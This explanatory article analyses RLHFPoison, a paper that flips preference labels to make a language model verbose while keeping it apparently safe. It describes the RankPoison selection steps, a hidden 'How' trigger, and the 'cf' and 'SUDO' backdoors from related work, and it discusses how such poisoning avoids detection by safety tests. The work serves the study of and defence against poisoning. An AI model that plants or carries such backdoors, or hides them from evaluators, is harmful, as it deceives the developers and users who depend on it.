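# RLHFPoison: poisoning a language model by flipping preference labels

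## How human rankings train a language model, and what a dishonest annotator can change

*RLHFPoison* is a research paper about corrupting a language model through the human judgements used to train it. Developers commonly finish training such a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rank higher. Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed a chosen 5% of these comparisons in a public dataset and trained a model on the result. It wrote longer answers than an untampered model on 73% of test prompts, while the share of harmful answers rose by about two and a half percentage points. They first posted the work in November 2023 as *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models*. The final version, *RLHFPoison*, appeared at the annual meeting of the Association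 for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok in August 2024.

### One comparison on its way into a model

A language model might give two answers to "How do you hotwire a car?", a question from the paper's tests. One refuses in a single sentence. The other also refuses, but runs for a paragraph and hints at the ignition wires. An annotator asked to choose the safer answer would pick the short one. The dataset then holds a preference pair, made up of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "lose"). The annotator decides only which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$.

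A model fresh from pre-training handles conversation badly, so developers first train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, does not use the pair. The resulting model is $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.

The pair does its work in the next stage, when developers train a reward model. They take a copy of the fine-tuned model, remove the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and put in its place a layer that yields a single number. That number, $R_\phi(x,y)$, is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. Annotators supply choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

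$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of those two answers. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when $y_w$ scores two points higher.

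Training then looks for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A pair adds little to the loss when its preferred answer scores far above its rejected one, and a lot when it scores far below.

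A label flip swaps the preferred and rejected marks and leaves the text unchanged. The harm it does follows from this formula. Let $d$ be the lead, in points, of the answer that the annotator honestly preferred. With the honest label, the pair contributes $-\log\sigma(d)$ to the loss. The slope of this term, $-\sigma(-d)$, is always negative, so training widens the lead as it reduces the loss. Flipping the label exchanges the two answers in the formula. The pair then contributes $-\log\sigma(-d)$, whose slope, $\sigma(d)$, is always positive, so training narrows the lead and eventually reverses it.

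If the safe answer already leads by two points, the honest label widens the lead with a force of 0.12, while the flipped label narrows it with a force of 0.88. A flip therefore exerts the most force on pairs that the reward model already ranked correctly by the widest margins.

Flipping one label among hundreds of thousands of pairs has almost no effect on the reward model. But the model uses the same weights for all pairs, so if the flipped pairs have something in common, their small effects add up. Flipping the hotwiring pair may push the reward model towards favouring long answers or towards favouring hints about ignition wires. The label doesn't determine which, so an attacker who only wants the model to favour long answers has to choose the pairs carefully.

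In the last stage the language model itself changes. It now goes by the name of policy, $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and it starts out as a copy of $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The policy writes answers, the reward model, now frozen, scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts $\theta$ in pursuit of

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[R_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

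The average is now over prompts from the dataset and answers from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, Wang and colleagues note, the policy tends to end up producing nonsense.

The penalty also determines how much a false reward changes the policy. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the exact solution, in which the best policy assigns each answer a probability proportional to $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. So if flipped labels raise one answer's score by $\beta$, that answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to any answer whose score is unchanged. PPO only approximates this solution, and the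 attacker has no control over this stage. Wang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, because the attack affects the policy only through the reward model and is weakened in the process.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss has the same form as the one used to train a reward model, but replaces the reward model's score with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more the policy favours an answer than a fixed reference model does. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this reference keeps the KL constraint in force.

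DPO is also vulnerable to flipped labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study a simplified policy in which fixed features of an answer, each with a learned weight, determine its probability. They prove that one flip shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the policy has learned so far. (The two slopes above follow the same pattern, since $\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)$ equals 1 for every $d$.) A similar identity holds for a reward model that is linear in its features. In a full neural network the shift still has an exact formula, but its value generally changes during training, which makes the effect of a flip harder to plan.

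### Flipping labels, adding pairs and planting triggers

Security researchers call this kind of attack data poisoning. The attacker corrupts part of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears mainly when the prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define label flipping as data poisoning by an attacker who can change only the training labels. They add that attackers can reach RLHF data because developers may deliberately gather it from many people.

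An attacker can also add new preference pairs to the dataset, which is called injection and allows much more freedom than flipping labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) assumes an attacker who can produce a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. Someone who flips labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset, and can push the scores only in the directions those comparisons offer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) counts both attacks among the demonstrated threats to RLHF on a fixed dataset and distinguishes them from ordinary noise such as annotators' honest mistakes, although a malicious flip and an honest mistake look the same on a single pair.

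Earlier attacks on RLHF did more than flip preference labels. In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues planted the trigger "cf" in a small experiment with film reviews, using GPT-2 as the language model and the even smaller DistilBERT as the reward model. They poisoned a tenth of the data so that the reward model gave high scores to false answers whenever the prompt contained "cf". After reinforcement learning, the language model answered "positive" when a prompt quoted a scathing review and asked for its "cf emotion". The attack succeeded 98% of the time, and accuracy on clean prompts fell by only about one percentage point. The attacker is a dishonest supplier who controls the whole training process and passes the model on to others.

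*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack by a dishonest annotator. The annotator writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, adds the word "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as preferred. The attacker wants the model to behave safely until a user types "SUDO", and then to comply with any request.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this on Anthropic's public preference data with LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, the share of test pairs in which it scored the safe answer higher fell from 75% to 44%. Getting the backdoor into the policy took about 5%, which they think might be impractical. They suspect that RLHF resists small amounts of poisoned data because it already has to work with annotators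 who often disagree.

One of Wang and colleagues' two complaints about these attacks is that a strange word like "cf" or "SUDO" makes the poisoned examples easy to find. At a 5% poisoning rate, roughly 2,100 prompts in Rando and Tramèr's data end in the same word, which should show up in a simple count of word frequencies. The complaint applies more to the choice of word than to the method, since Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model just as easily with a lone dollar sign or a row of question marks. Still, any such trigger leaves a trace in the text that flipping labels alone would not. For their own backdoor variant, Wang and colleagues chose the word "How", which many prompts in the dataset already contain.

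Their other complaint is about realism. In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues describe a process in which the dataset's collectors supply both questions and answers, and annotators only rank the answers, "without changing or adding any data". Kusaka and colleagues agree that an attacker who can change only the labels is arguably the most realistic kind. The situation is usually reversed in fields such as malware detection where, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, outsiders can submit files but someone else labels them, so a realistic attacker controls the examples but not the labels.

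The argument holds for only some pipelines. It has little bearing on *BadGPT*, whose attacker is not an annotator. In the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, and so could easily have added "SUDO". Wang and colleagues used the same data for one of their additional experiments. Developers could have different people write the prompts and rank the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest, but whoever ranks the answers could still flip labels. Label flipping is therefore better seen as the minimum that any annotator can do, which is reason enough to study it.

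### What the attacker knows, and why the target was length

The attacker in *RLHFPoison* can only swap preference labels, but sees the entire dataset before choosing which pairs to flip. The attacker also has a clean reward model, trained on the data before any flips, and uses it to estimate how much each flip would disturb the safety training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case and leave attackers who see only a small portion of the data to future work.

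RLHFPoison makes a strong assumption, that the attacker can survey the whole dataset before choosing which labels to flip. The main dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has about 330,000 entries, so flipping 5% means choosing some 16,500 labels. A hired annotator sees only one batch of pairs and could flip only the labels in it. The assumption fits an insider with access to the finished file much better, or someone who edits an open dataset and republishes it. The paper's claim to realism therefore applies only to how the attacker changes the data, not to how much the attacker knows about it. The attack's use of a clean reward model is a smaller problem. In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues concede that such a model is hard to get in practice, but in the final version they replaced it with a publicly available moderation model, and the attack did slightly better on five of their six measures.

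Wang and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory to explain why an annotator would lie. It shows that under any reasonable voting rule with three or more candidates, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. The theorem supports their point only by analogy, because annotators who compare two answers at a time are not quite voters in that sense.

The attack is meant to make the model's answers longer. Commercial services commonly charge by the token (a word or fragment of a word), so longer answers cost users more. They also take more of the provider's computation. It is less clear who would profit, and a saboteur seems a more likely culprit than a greedy annotator. Length is convenient for an experiment because a program can measure it, both when choosing pairs to flip and when checking the result.

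Wang and colleagues also wanted a goal unrelated to safety, because the developer's usual safety tests would expose an attack that made the model obviously harmful. They set out to learn whether an attacker could add an extra behaviour while the model's answers stayed harmless, so they chose answer length, which they describe as "orthogonal" to safety.

The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Wang and colleagues trained their reward models only on the harmlessness labels. Each flip therefore marks the answer an annotator judged more harmful as the preferred one, and the attacker has to find the pairs where this does the least damage.

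## How RankPoison chooses which labels to flip

RankPoison, the selection method in *RLHFPoison*, picks pairs whose two answers differ a lot in length but hardly at all in safety. It uses three simple rules that a program can apply to every pair in the dataset, called Target Candidate Selection, the Quality Filter and Maximum Disparity Selection.

### Step 1: the preferred answer must be shorter

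Flipping a label can teach the reward model to favour longer answers only if the annotator rejected the longer answer. RankPoison therefore keeps only pairs with $\mathrm{len}(y_w) < \mathrm{len}(y_l)$, where $\mathrm{len}$ counts tokens. Flipping any other pair would reward the shorter answer or, if both answers are equally long, have no effect on the preference for length.

This rule probably leaves more than half of the dataset. The clean reward model scores the longer answer higher on only 41.5% of test pairs, which suggests that the annotators mostly preferred the shorter one. Random Flip, the simpler attack that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, picks its flips at random from the remaining pairs.

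### Step 2: the two answers must be about equally safe

Some of the remaining pairs contain a short refusal and long instructions for a crime. Flipping such a pair would teach the reward model to favour length, but also to favour the criminal instructions. The Quality Filter is meant to remove these pairs. It gives each pair a Quality Filter Score (QFS), which measures how much a flip would change the clean reward model's loss on that pair.

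If the preferred answer leads by $d = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)$ under the clean reward model $R$, a flip changes the pair's loss from $-\log\sigma(d)$ to $-\log\sigma(-d)$. Since $-\log\sigma(t) = \log(1+e^{-t})$, the difference is

$$\log(1+e^{d}) - \log(1+e^{-d}) = \log\frac{e^{d}\,(1+e^{-d})}{1+e^{-d}} = \log e^{d} = d$$

The middle step uses the fact that $1+e^{d}$ equals $e^{d}(1+e^{-d})$. The size of the change is therefore exactly the gap between the two scores:

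$$\mathrm{QFS}(x,y_w,y_l) = |R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)|$$

A flip raises the loss from 0.598 to 0.798 if the preferred answer leads by 0.2 points, and from 0.049 to 3.049 if it leads by 3 points. RankPoison keeps the pairs with the smallest scores, up to a share $a$ of the whole training set. In the main experiment, $a$ is 25%, or about 82,500 pairs.

The loss is a slightly odd thing to measure, because training moves the weights according to the slope of the loss, and a flip changes the slope with respect to a pair's lead by the same amount for every pair. The direction in which the flip pushes the weights does vary. In a reward model that is linear in its features, a pair's lead is $d = \phi\cdot\Delta$, where $\phi$ is the clean model's learned weights and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' features. A flip shifts the gradient by $\Delta$, so the QFS, which is $|\phi\cdot\Delta|$,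 measures how far the flip pushes along the learned weights. A near-tie pushes almost at right angles to them, which explains why reversing one should do little damage to the safety training. This account is only rough, because a neural network is not linear.

Independent evidence also suggests that labels on near-ties carry little information. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, measured the same gap on Anthropic's public preference data, averaged over ten reward models. They sorted the pairs by gap, split them into ten groups and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on gaps around zero picked the preferred answer only about half the time. When the researchers had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs, its labels matched the originals on 54.4% of the near-ties, against 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps. Unlike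 honest errors on near-ties, which have no consistent direction, RankPoison's flips all favour longer answers.

Many near-ties are hard for people too. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators labelled a closely related dataset from the same group at Peking University. They had to rank every safe answer above every harmful one, so the real near-ties should mostly be pairs where both answers are safe or both are harmful. Annotators agreed on which answer was less harmful only 61% of the time. When both answers are safe, their guidelines favour one that offers advice and legal background over a bare refusal. If the same guidelines applied to PKU-SafeRLHF, some of the labels that RankPoison flips may already have been wrong.

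A small gap can also mean that the clean reward model failed to detect a real difference in safety. It scores the safer answer higher on only 70% of test pairs, so some of the flips that pass the filter must be harmful.

Because the QFS uses the absolute value of the gap, RankPoison treats a gap of −3 exactly like a gap of 3 and discards both pairs. In about a quarter of the pairs that Wang, Zheng and colleagues examined, the average gap was negative, meaning that the reward models scored the rejected answer higher. Many of these labels look like mistakes. A reward model trained only on the lowest-ranked pairs did worse than guessing, and flipping those pairs' labels improved the model. An attacker who sorted by the signed gap would flip the likely mistakes first, and might make answers longer while making the reward model more accurate.

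### Step 3: the lengths must differ as much as possible

RankPoison ranks the pairs that pass the filter by their Maximum Disparity Score (MDS):

$$\mathrm{MDS}(x,y_w,y_l) = \mathrm{len}(y_l) - \mathrm{len}(y_w)$$

RankPoison then flips the pairs with the highest scores, up to a share $b$ of the training set (the poisoning ratio). At 5%, it flips one in five of the pairs that the filter kept.

Wang and colleagues cite *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) for the idea that larger differences work better. In that report, a reward model trained on Chinese data was more accurate than one trained on English data, because in most of the Chinese pairs one answer was clearly better. This only loosely supports the idea, since those answers differed in quality, not length. A more relevant finding is that on the Chinese test pairs where the reward model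 departed furthest from human judgement, it had given the higher score to a notably longer answer. Reward models seem to pick up a preference for length quite easily, even from unpoisoned labels.

A simpler argument for this step is that the attacker can flip only a limited number of labels, and each flip rewards every difference between the two answers, not just length. Length accounts for much more of the overall difference when one answer is 150 tokens longer than when it is five tokens longer.

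If the cut-off $b$ rises to 20% while the cut-off $a$ stays at 25%, RankPoison flips four out of every five pairs that the filter kept, including many with only a small difference in length. Wang and colleagues think this is why the attack weakens at poisoning ratios above 5%.

RankPoison also scores each pair on its own and does not account for how the flips combine. Yang and colleagues study a simplified setting where the effect of each flip is known in advance. In that setting, an attacker could instead look for a set of flips whose effects add up to a chosen total.

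### An invented example

The eight pairs below are invented. Because 5% of eight pairs is less than one pair, the example uses $a$ = 50% (four pairs) and $b$ = 25% (two pairs).

| Pair | Tokens: preferred / rejected | Clean model's scores: preferred / rejected | QFS | MDS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 130 | 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.2 | 90 | **Flipped** |
| B | 35 / 210 | 2.1 / −0.9 | 3.0 | 175 | Removed in step 2 |
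| C | 120 / 45 | 1.9 / 0.3 | – | – | Removed in step 1 |
| D | 60 / 75 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.1 | 15 | Not chosen in step 3 |
| E | 50 / 160 | −0.6 / −1.1 | 0.5 | 110 | **Flipped** |
| F | 90 / 70 | 0.2 / 0.6 | – | – | Removed in step 1 |
| G | 30 / 65 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.4 | 35 | Not chosen in step 3 |
| H | 45 / 190 | −1.0 / 0.8 | 1.8 | 145 | Removed in step 2 |

Step 1 removes C and F, whose preferred answers are already the longer ones. Of the six pairs left, step 2 keeps the four with the smallest QFS, which are D, A, G and E. Step 3 flips the labels of the two with the largest difference in length, E and A.

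Flipping B would give the largest gain in length of any pair, but step 2 removes it because the clean reward model scores its two answers three points apart, so a flip would work directly against the safety training. Step 2 also removes H because of its large score gap, although the clean model scores H's rejected answer higher and a flip might have corrected a mistake. Without step 2, RankPoison would flip B and H. Random Flip would draw two of the six pairs left after step 1, and would include B one time in three.

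### What happens without the filter

Wang and colleagues tested two variants of the attack, one without the Quality Filter and one with a different model computing the QFS. The table compares both with the standard attack and an untampered model. "Longer" is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model gives a longer answer than the untampered one. "Harmful" is the Harmfulness Ratio, the share of answers that a separate moderation model rates as harmful. The last column shows how often the reward model scores the safer of two answers higher.

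| Setting | Average length (tokens) | Longer | Harmful | Reward model's safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 63.10 | – | 7.41% | 69.92% |
| RankPoison | 85.63 | 73.10% | 9.90% | 68.95% |
| RankPoison, no Quality Filter | 116.12 | 82.41% | 16.67% | 65.76% |
| RankPoison, filter using BeaverDam-7B | 90.76 | 75.72% | 8.31% | 65.40% |

Removing the filter raised the average answer length from 85.63 to 116.12 tokens, but it also raised the Harmfulness Ratio from 9.90% to 16.67%. The filter is worthwhile for an attacker who wants to pass a safety test, because it removes about 73% of the extra harm while removing about 58% of the extra length, both measured relative to the untampered model.

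RankPoison without its filter produced harmful answers more often than Random Flip, which also has no filter and produced them 13.65% of the time. Flipping the pairs with the largest differences in length therefore harms safety more than flipping pairs at random, probably because the largest differences in safety data are often between a brief refusal and a detailed harmful answer. Length and safety are linked in this dataset, which weakens the paper's description of length as "orthogonal" to safety. The attack depends on the filter to separate the two.

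### Does the attacker need a clean reward model?

In the final version of the paper, Wang and colleagues test this by replacing the clean reward model with BeaverDam-7B, a public moderation model from the *BeaverTails* project. BeaverDam-7B takes a question and its answer and estimates the probability of harm in each of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They scored each answer's harmfulness with it and used the gap between the two answers' scores as the QFS. The attack still worked, as the poisoned model gave longer answers on 75.72% of prompts and 8.31% of its answers were harmful.

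The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because BeaverDam-7B also measures the Harmfulness Ratio. If it gives low scores to some kind of harm, the filter lets through pairs that teach that harm, and the test fails to detect it in the trained model's responses.

The other safety measures are mixed. The clean reward model, which played no part in choosing these flips, gave the poisoned model's answers a slightly higher average score than under the standard attack (2.76 against 2.69). But the poisoned reward model picked the safer answer on only 65.40% of test pairs, slightly less often than with no filter. This may be because a moderation model gives two plainly harmful answers almost the same score even when one is much worse, so the filter would treat them as nearly tied.

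The attacker needs a model that can detect when two answers are about equally safe, but it doesn't have to be a reward model trained on the target data. BeaverDam-7B is an unusually close substitute because the group that made it also built the preference dataset. Someone attacking a company's private data, with its own rules about what counts as harmful, might not find as close a substitute.

In RankPoison's setting, the attacker has the complete labelled dataset and could train a clean reward model from it. Wang and colleagues needed about eight hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips to train a reward model and a policy together. A public reward model would be more useful to someone who attacks during annotation, before most of the honest labels exist.

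### Adding a trigger or changing the target

For the backdoor variant, step 1 also requires the prompt to contain the word "How". The flips therefore favour longer responses only on "How" prompts, and the labels on other prompts are unchanged. A model trained on these labels can reduce its loss by treating the two kinds of prompt differently, which is what the attacker wants.

Wang and colleagues also lower $a$ from 25% to 10%, because fewer than 25% of the prompts contain "How" and the original cut-off would have removed nothing. Even 10% may remove very little. Their results for test pairs with and without the trigger imply that "How" appears in roughly 16% to 19% of them. If the training data is similar, only about a tenth of the training set passes step 1. The poisoning ratio stays at 5% of the whole set, so the attacker has to flip more than a quarter of the labels on "How" prompts.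 This makes harmful flips much harder to avoid than in the main attack.

Targeting a different behaviour changes steps 1 and 3 but not step 2. Wang and colleagues also tried to make a model use exclamation marks, by flipping 5% of the labels towards answers that contain more of them. For any property $g(y)$ of an answer that a program can measure, step 1 keeps the pairs with $g(y_w) < g(y_l)$, and step 3 ranks them by $g(y_l) - g(y_w)$. The property has to be common enough in the data, because flipping labels cannot reward a behaviour that none of the answers show. At a 5% poisoning ratio, the attacker needs some 16,500 pairs in which the rejected answer has more of the property, preferably pairs whose two answers are about equally safe.

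## What the flipped labels did to the models, and how well the change was hidden

Wang and colleagues trained all their models in the same way and changed only the labels that the reward model learned from. They started with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and fine-tuned it on Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instructions and responses. They then trained a reward model for two passes over the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and ran PPO for one pass over the prompts from the same dataset. They ran these two stages with the original labels to produce the untampered model, then repeated them for each attack with 5% of the labels flipped.

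### Longer answers, and more harmful ones

Each finished model answered the same test prompts, always choosing the most probable next token so that other researchers could reproduce the results.

| | Untampered | Random Flip | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Longer Length Ratio | – | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Harmfulness Ratio | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |
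| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |
| Reward model's length accuracy | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
| Clean reward score | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |

The Longer Length Ratio is the share of prompts on which a poisoned model's answer is longer than the untampered model's. An answer counts towards the Harmfulness Ratio if BeaverDam-7B puts the probability of harm above 0.5 in any category. Length accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher. The clean reward score is the average score the clean reward model gives the finished model's answers.

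RankPoison lengthened the average answer by 36%, or 22.5 tokens. When asked how to make a bomb at home, the unpoisoned model refused in 46 tokens. The poisoned model took 127 tokens to refuse, mostly because it repeated that bombs are illegal and not worth the risk.

Random Flip is a tougher comparison than its name suggests because it shares RankPoison's first step, so every label it flips also favours the longer answer. This produced 10.4 extra tokens. RankPoison's other two steps more than doubled that gain and cut the extra harm from 6.2 percentage points to 2.5. Wang and colleagues did not test flips chosen without regard to length, so it is unclear how much harm flipping 5% of labels at random would do.

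On test pairs, the poisoned reward model scores the longer answer higher almost exactly half the time. The attack mostly cancelled the preference for short answers that the original labels had taught, and did not create a strong preference for long ones.

A model can score well below 50% on the Longer Length Ratio even if its answers are the same length on average. On another dataset, Random Flip barely changed the average length (42.34 tokens before, 42.49 after) but gave longer answers on only 42.74% of prompts. This is probably because two similar models that always choose the most probable token will sometimes give identical answers, which don't count as longer. RankPoison's 73.10% is therefore probably a somewhat bigger effect than a comparison with 50% suggests.

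The result also held when the models sampled their answers at random instead. In that setting, RankPoison raised the average length from 72.88 to 97.30 tokens and the Harmfulness Ratio from 7.28% to 10.30%.

### How well the attack stayed hidden

The reward model's safety accuracy fell by only one percentage point. A drop that small is unlikely to raise suspicion, which supports the claim that the attack is stealthy. The clean reward score rose from 2.54 to 2.69, which surprised Wang and colleagues. But RankPoison used the same clean reward model to choose which labels to flip, so the flips should do little damage by that model's standards. The score is also an average, which can hide the worst answers, and it rose even though more of the answers became harmful.

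Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. It was 5.81 for the untampered model and 5.80 for the poisoned one, which suggests that the attack did not damage the model's general command of language. But Wang and colleagues measured it on answers that GPT-4 had written to a standard set of instructions, so it would not detect padding in the poisoned model's own answers.

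The researchers also had GPT-4 score pairs of answers for helpfulness. The poisoned model's answer scored higher on 17.78% of test questions and the untampered model's on 11.61%, with equal scores on the remaining 70.61%. They told GPT-4 to rate "helpfulness and level of detail", which favours longer answers. GPT-4 also tends to score long answers higher when it acts as a judge, according to research summarised in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that quality held up. It does give good evidence that the attack would pass this kind of test, and a developer who relied on GPT-4's scores might even mistake the padding for an improvement.

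In another test, GPT-4 judged whether each answer from a poisoned model was both longer than the untampered model's answer and equally harmless. It said yes for 47.77% of RankPoison's answers and 31.89% of Random Flip's. Both figures are about 25 percentage points below the share of answers that were actually longer. If harm explained this gap, the gap should be larger for Random Flip, which produced more harmful answers. The test therefore adds little evidence that RankPoison preserves safety.

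The main evidence that the attack was not well hidden is that harmful answers became a third more common. The published percentages fit a test set of about 1,500 prompts, which would mean roughly 150 harmful answers instead of 113. Luck in the choice of prompts would not usually produce a difference that large. But Wang and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars, and two training runs on identical data can also differ. The changes in clean reward score and safety accuracy may be just noise. The increase in answer length is much harder to dismiss as noise, especially since another group has reproduced it.

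A developer would not have an untampered copy of the model to compare with. A Harmfulness Ratio of 9.90% and an average answer length of 86 tokens look suspicious only next to the untampered model's 7.41% and 63 tokens. The developer could instead compare the finished model with an earlier release, or with the same model before reinforcement learning. Whether the extra length stood out would then depend on how much answers normally grow during training.

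### Would ordinary length growth mask the attack?

RLHF often makes answers longer even without an attacker. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based on length alone reproduces most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Li, Lou and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-8B against a public reward model, using a relative of PPO. Its average answer on a benchmark of difficult prompts doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward came from a checklist of things an answer should contain, answers nearly tripled during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

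Training against a reward model does not always make answers longer, though. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model's answers to open-ended instructions averaged 668 tokens before this training. The average rose to 729 tokens when the training prompts were chat requests, but fell to 400 when they were maths problems.

Given changes this large and varied, a 36% increase in answer length would not by itself point to an attack. A developer training a new model on new data would probably not notice it. But a developer who retrained an existing model with the same settings and got answers a third longer would have good reason to investigate.

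The comparison with Wang and colleagues is imperfect, because most of this growth comes from training on general quality, where longer answers often score better. Their reward model learned only from harmlessness labels, which favour short answers, so a developer would have less reason to expect growth. They also do not report how long the answers were before PPO, so the normal change in their setup is unknown.

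Some developers now watch length closely. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes responses growing rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The developers added a bonus for shorter responses, which cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy. Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for answers that were long compared with others to the same prompt, and Qwen3-8B's average answer ended at 1,178 tokens, close to its starting length. Measures like these might cancel much of RankPoison's effect even if no one noticed the flipped labels, but neither team tried them on poisoned data.

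### The "How" backdoor

Wang and colleagues tested the backdoored models separately on prompts with and without the trigger word.

| Model | "How" in prompt | Average length | Longer Length Ratio | Harmfulness Ratio | Safety accuracy | Length accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Yes | 65.27 | – | 1.87% | 70.97% | 32.89% |
| Untampered | No | 62.26 | – | 8.49% | 69.72% | 43.55% |
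| Random Flip | Yes | 67.08 | 45.90% | 9.70% | 62.65% | 58.63% |
| Random Flip | No | 61.29 | 37.62% | 19.60% | 70.05% | 44.04% |
| RankPoison | Yes | 80.82 | 70.15% | 2.61% | 60.15% | 64.82% |
| RankPoison | No | 71.09 | 54.37% | 14.26% | 70.09% | 44.32% |

On "How" prompts, which contain the trigger, RankPoison added 15.6 tokens to the average answer, an increase of 24%, while Random Flip added fewer than two. A good backdoor would not change answers to prompts without the trigger, but RankPoison added 8.8 tokens to those too, more than half of the increase on "How" prompts.

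The change was confined to trigger prompts much more in the reward model than in the policy. The reward model's length accuracy almost doubled on "How" prompts and barely changed on the others. The leak to other prompts must therefore have arisen mainly during PPO, probably because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt and behavior learned on one kind spreads to the rest.

The backdoor attack also raised the rate of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger word "How", from 8.49% to 14.26%, although it flipped no labels on those prompts. On prompts with the trigger, the rate rose from 1.87% to 2.61%, which is probably two extra harmful answers out of 268. Since most prompts lack the trigger, about 12% of the backdoored model's answers are harmful overall, compared with 9.90% under the standard attack. Limiting the flips to "How" prompts therefore made the model easier to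 catch with an ordinary safety test.

The reward model's safety accuracy on trigger prompts also fell, from 70.97% to 60.15%. Across the whole test set it fell by only about one and a half points, so a developer would have to guess the trigger, or test many common words, to find the damage.

### Why the reward model's accuracy did not predict the policy's behaviour

In the backdoor's safety results, changes in the reward model's accuracy did not match changes in the policy. Without the trigger, the reward model ranked answers as well as before, but the policy became more harmful. With the trigger, the reward model ranked them much worse, but the policy hardly changed. In the main experiment, Random Flip also left safety accuracy almost unchanged while nearly doubling the share of harmful answers.

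Higher length accuracy in the reward model also did not always mean longer answers from the policy. Wang and colleagues trained poisoned reward models for one, two and three passes over the data. A single pass gave the highest length accuracy but produced the policy with the shortest answers. They list how a reward model's accuracy relates to the policy's behaviour as an unresolved question.

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on how much higher. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a lead of $0.1\beta$ multiplies an answer's odds against the other answer by only about 1.1. A reward model that gave every longer answer this lead would have a length accuracy of 100% but would barely change the policy.

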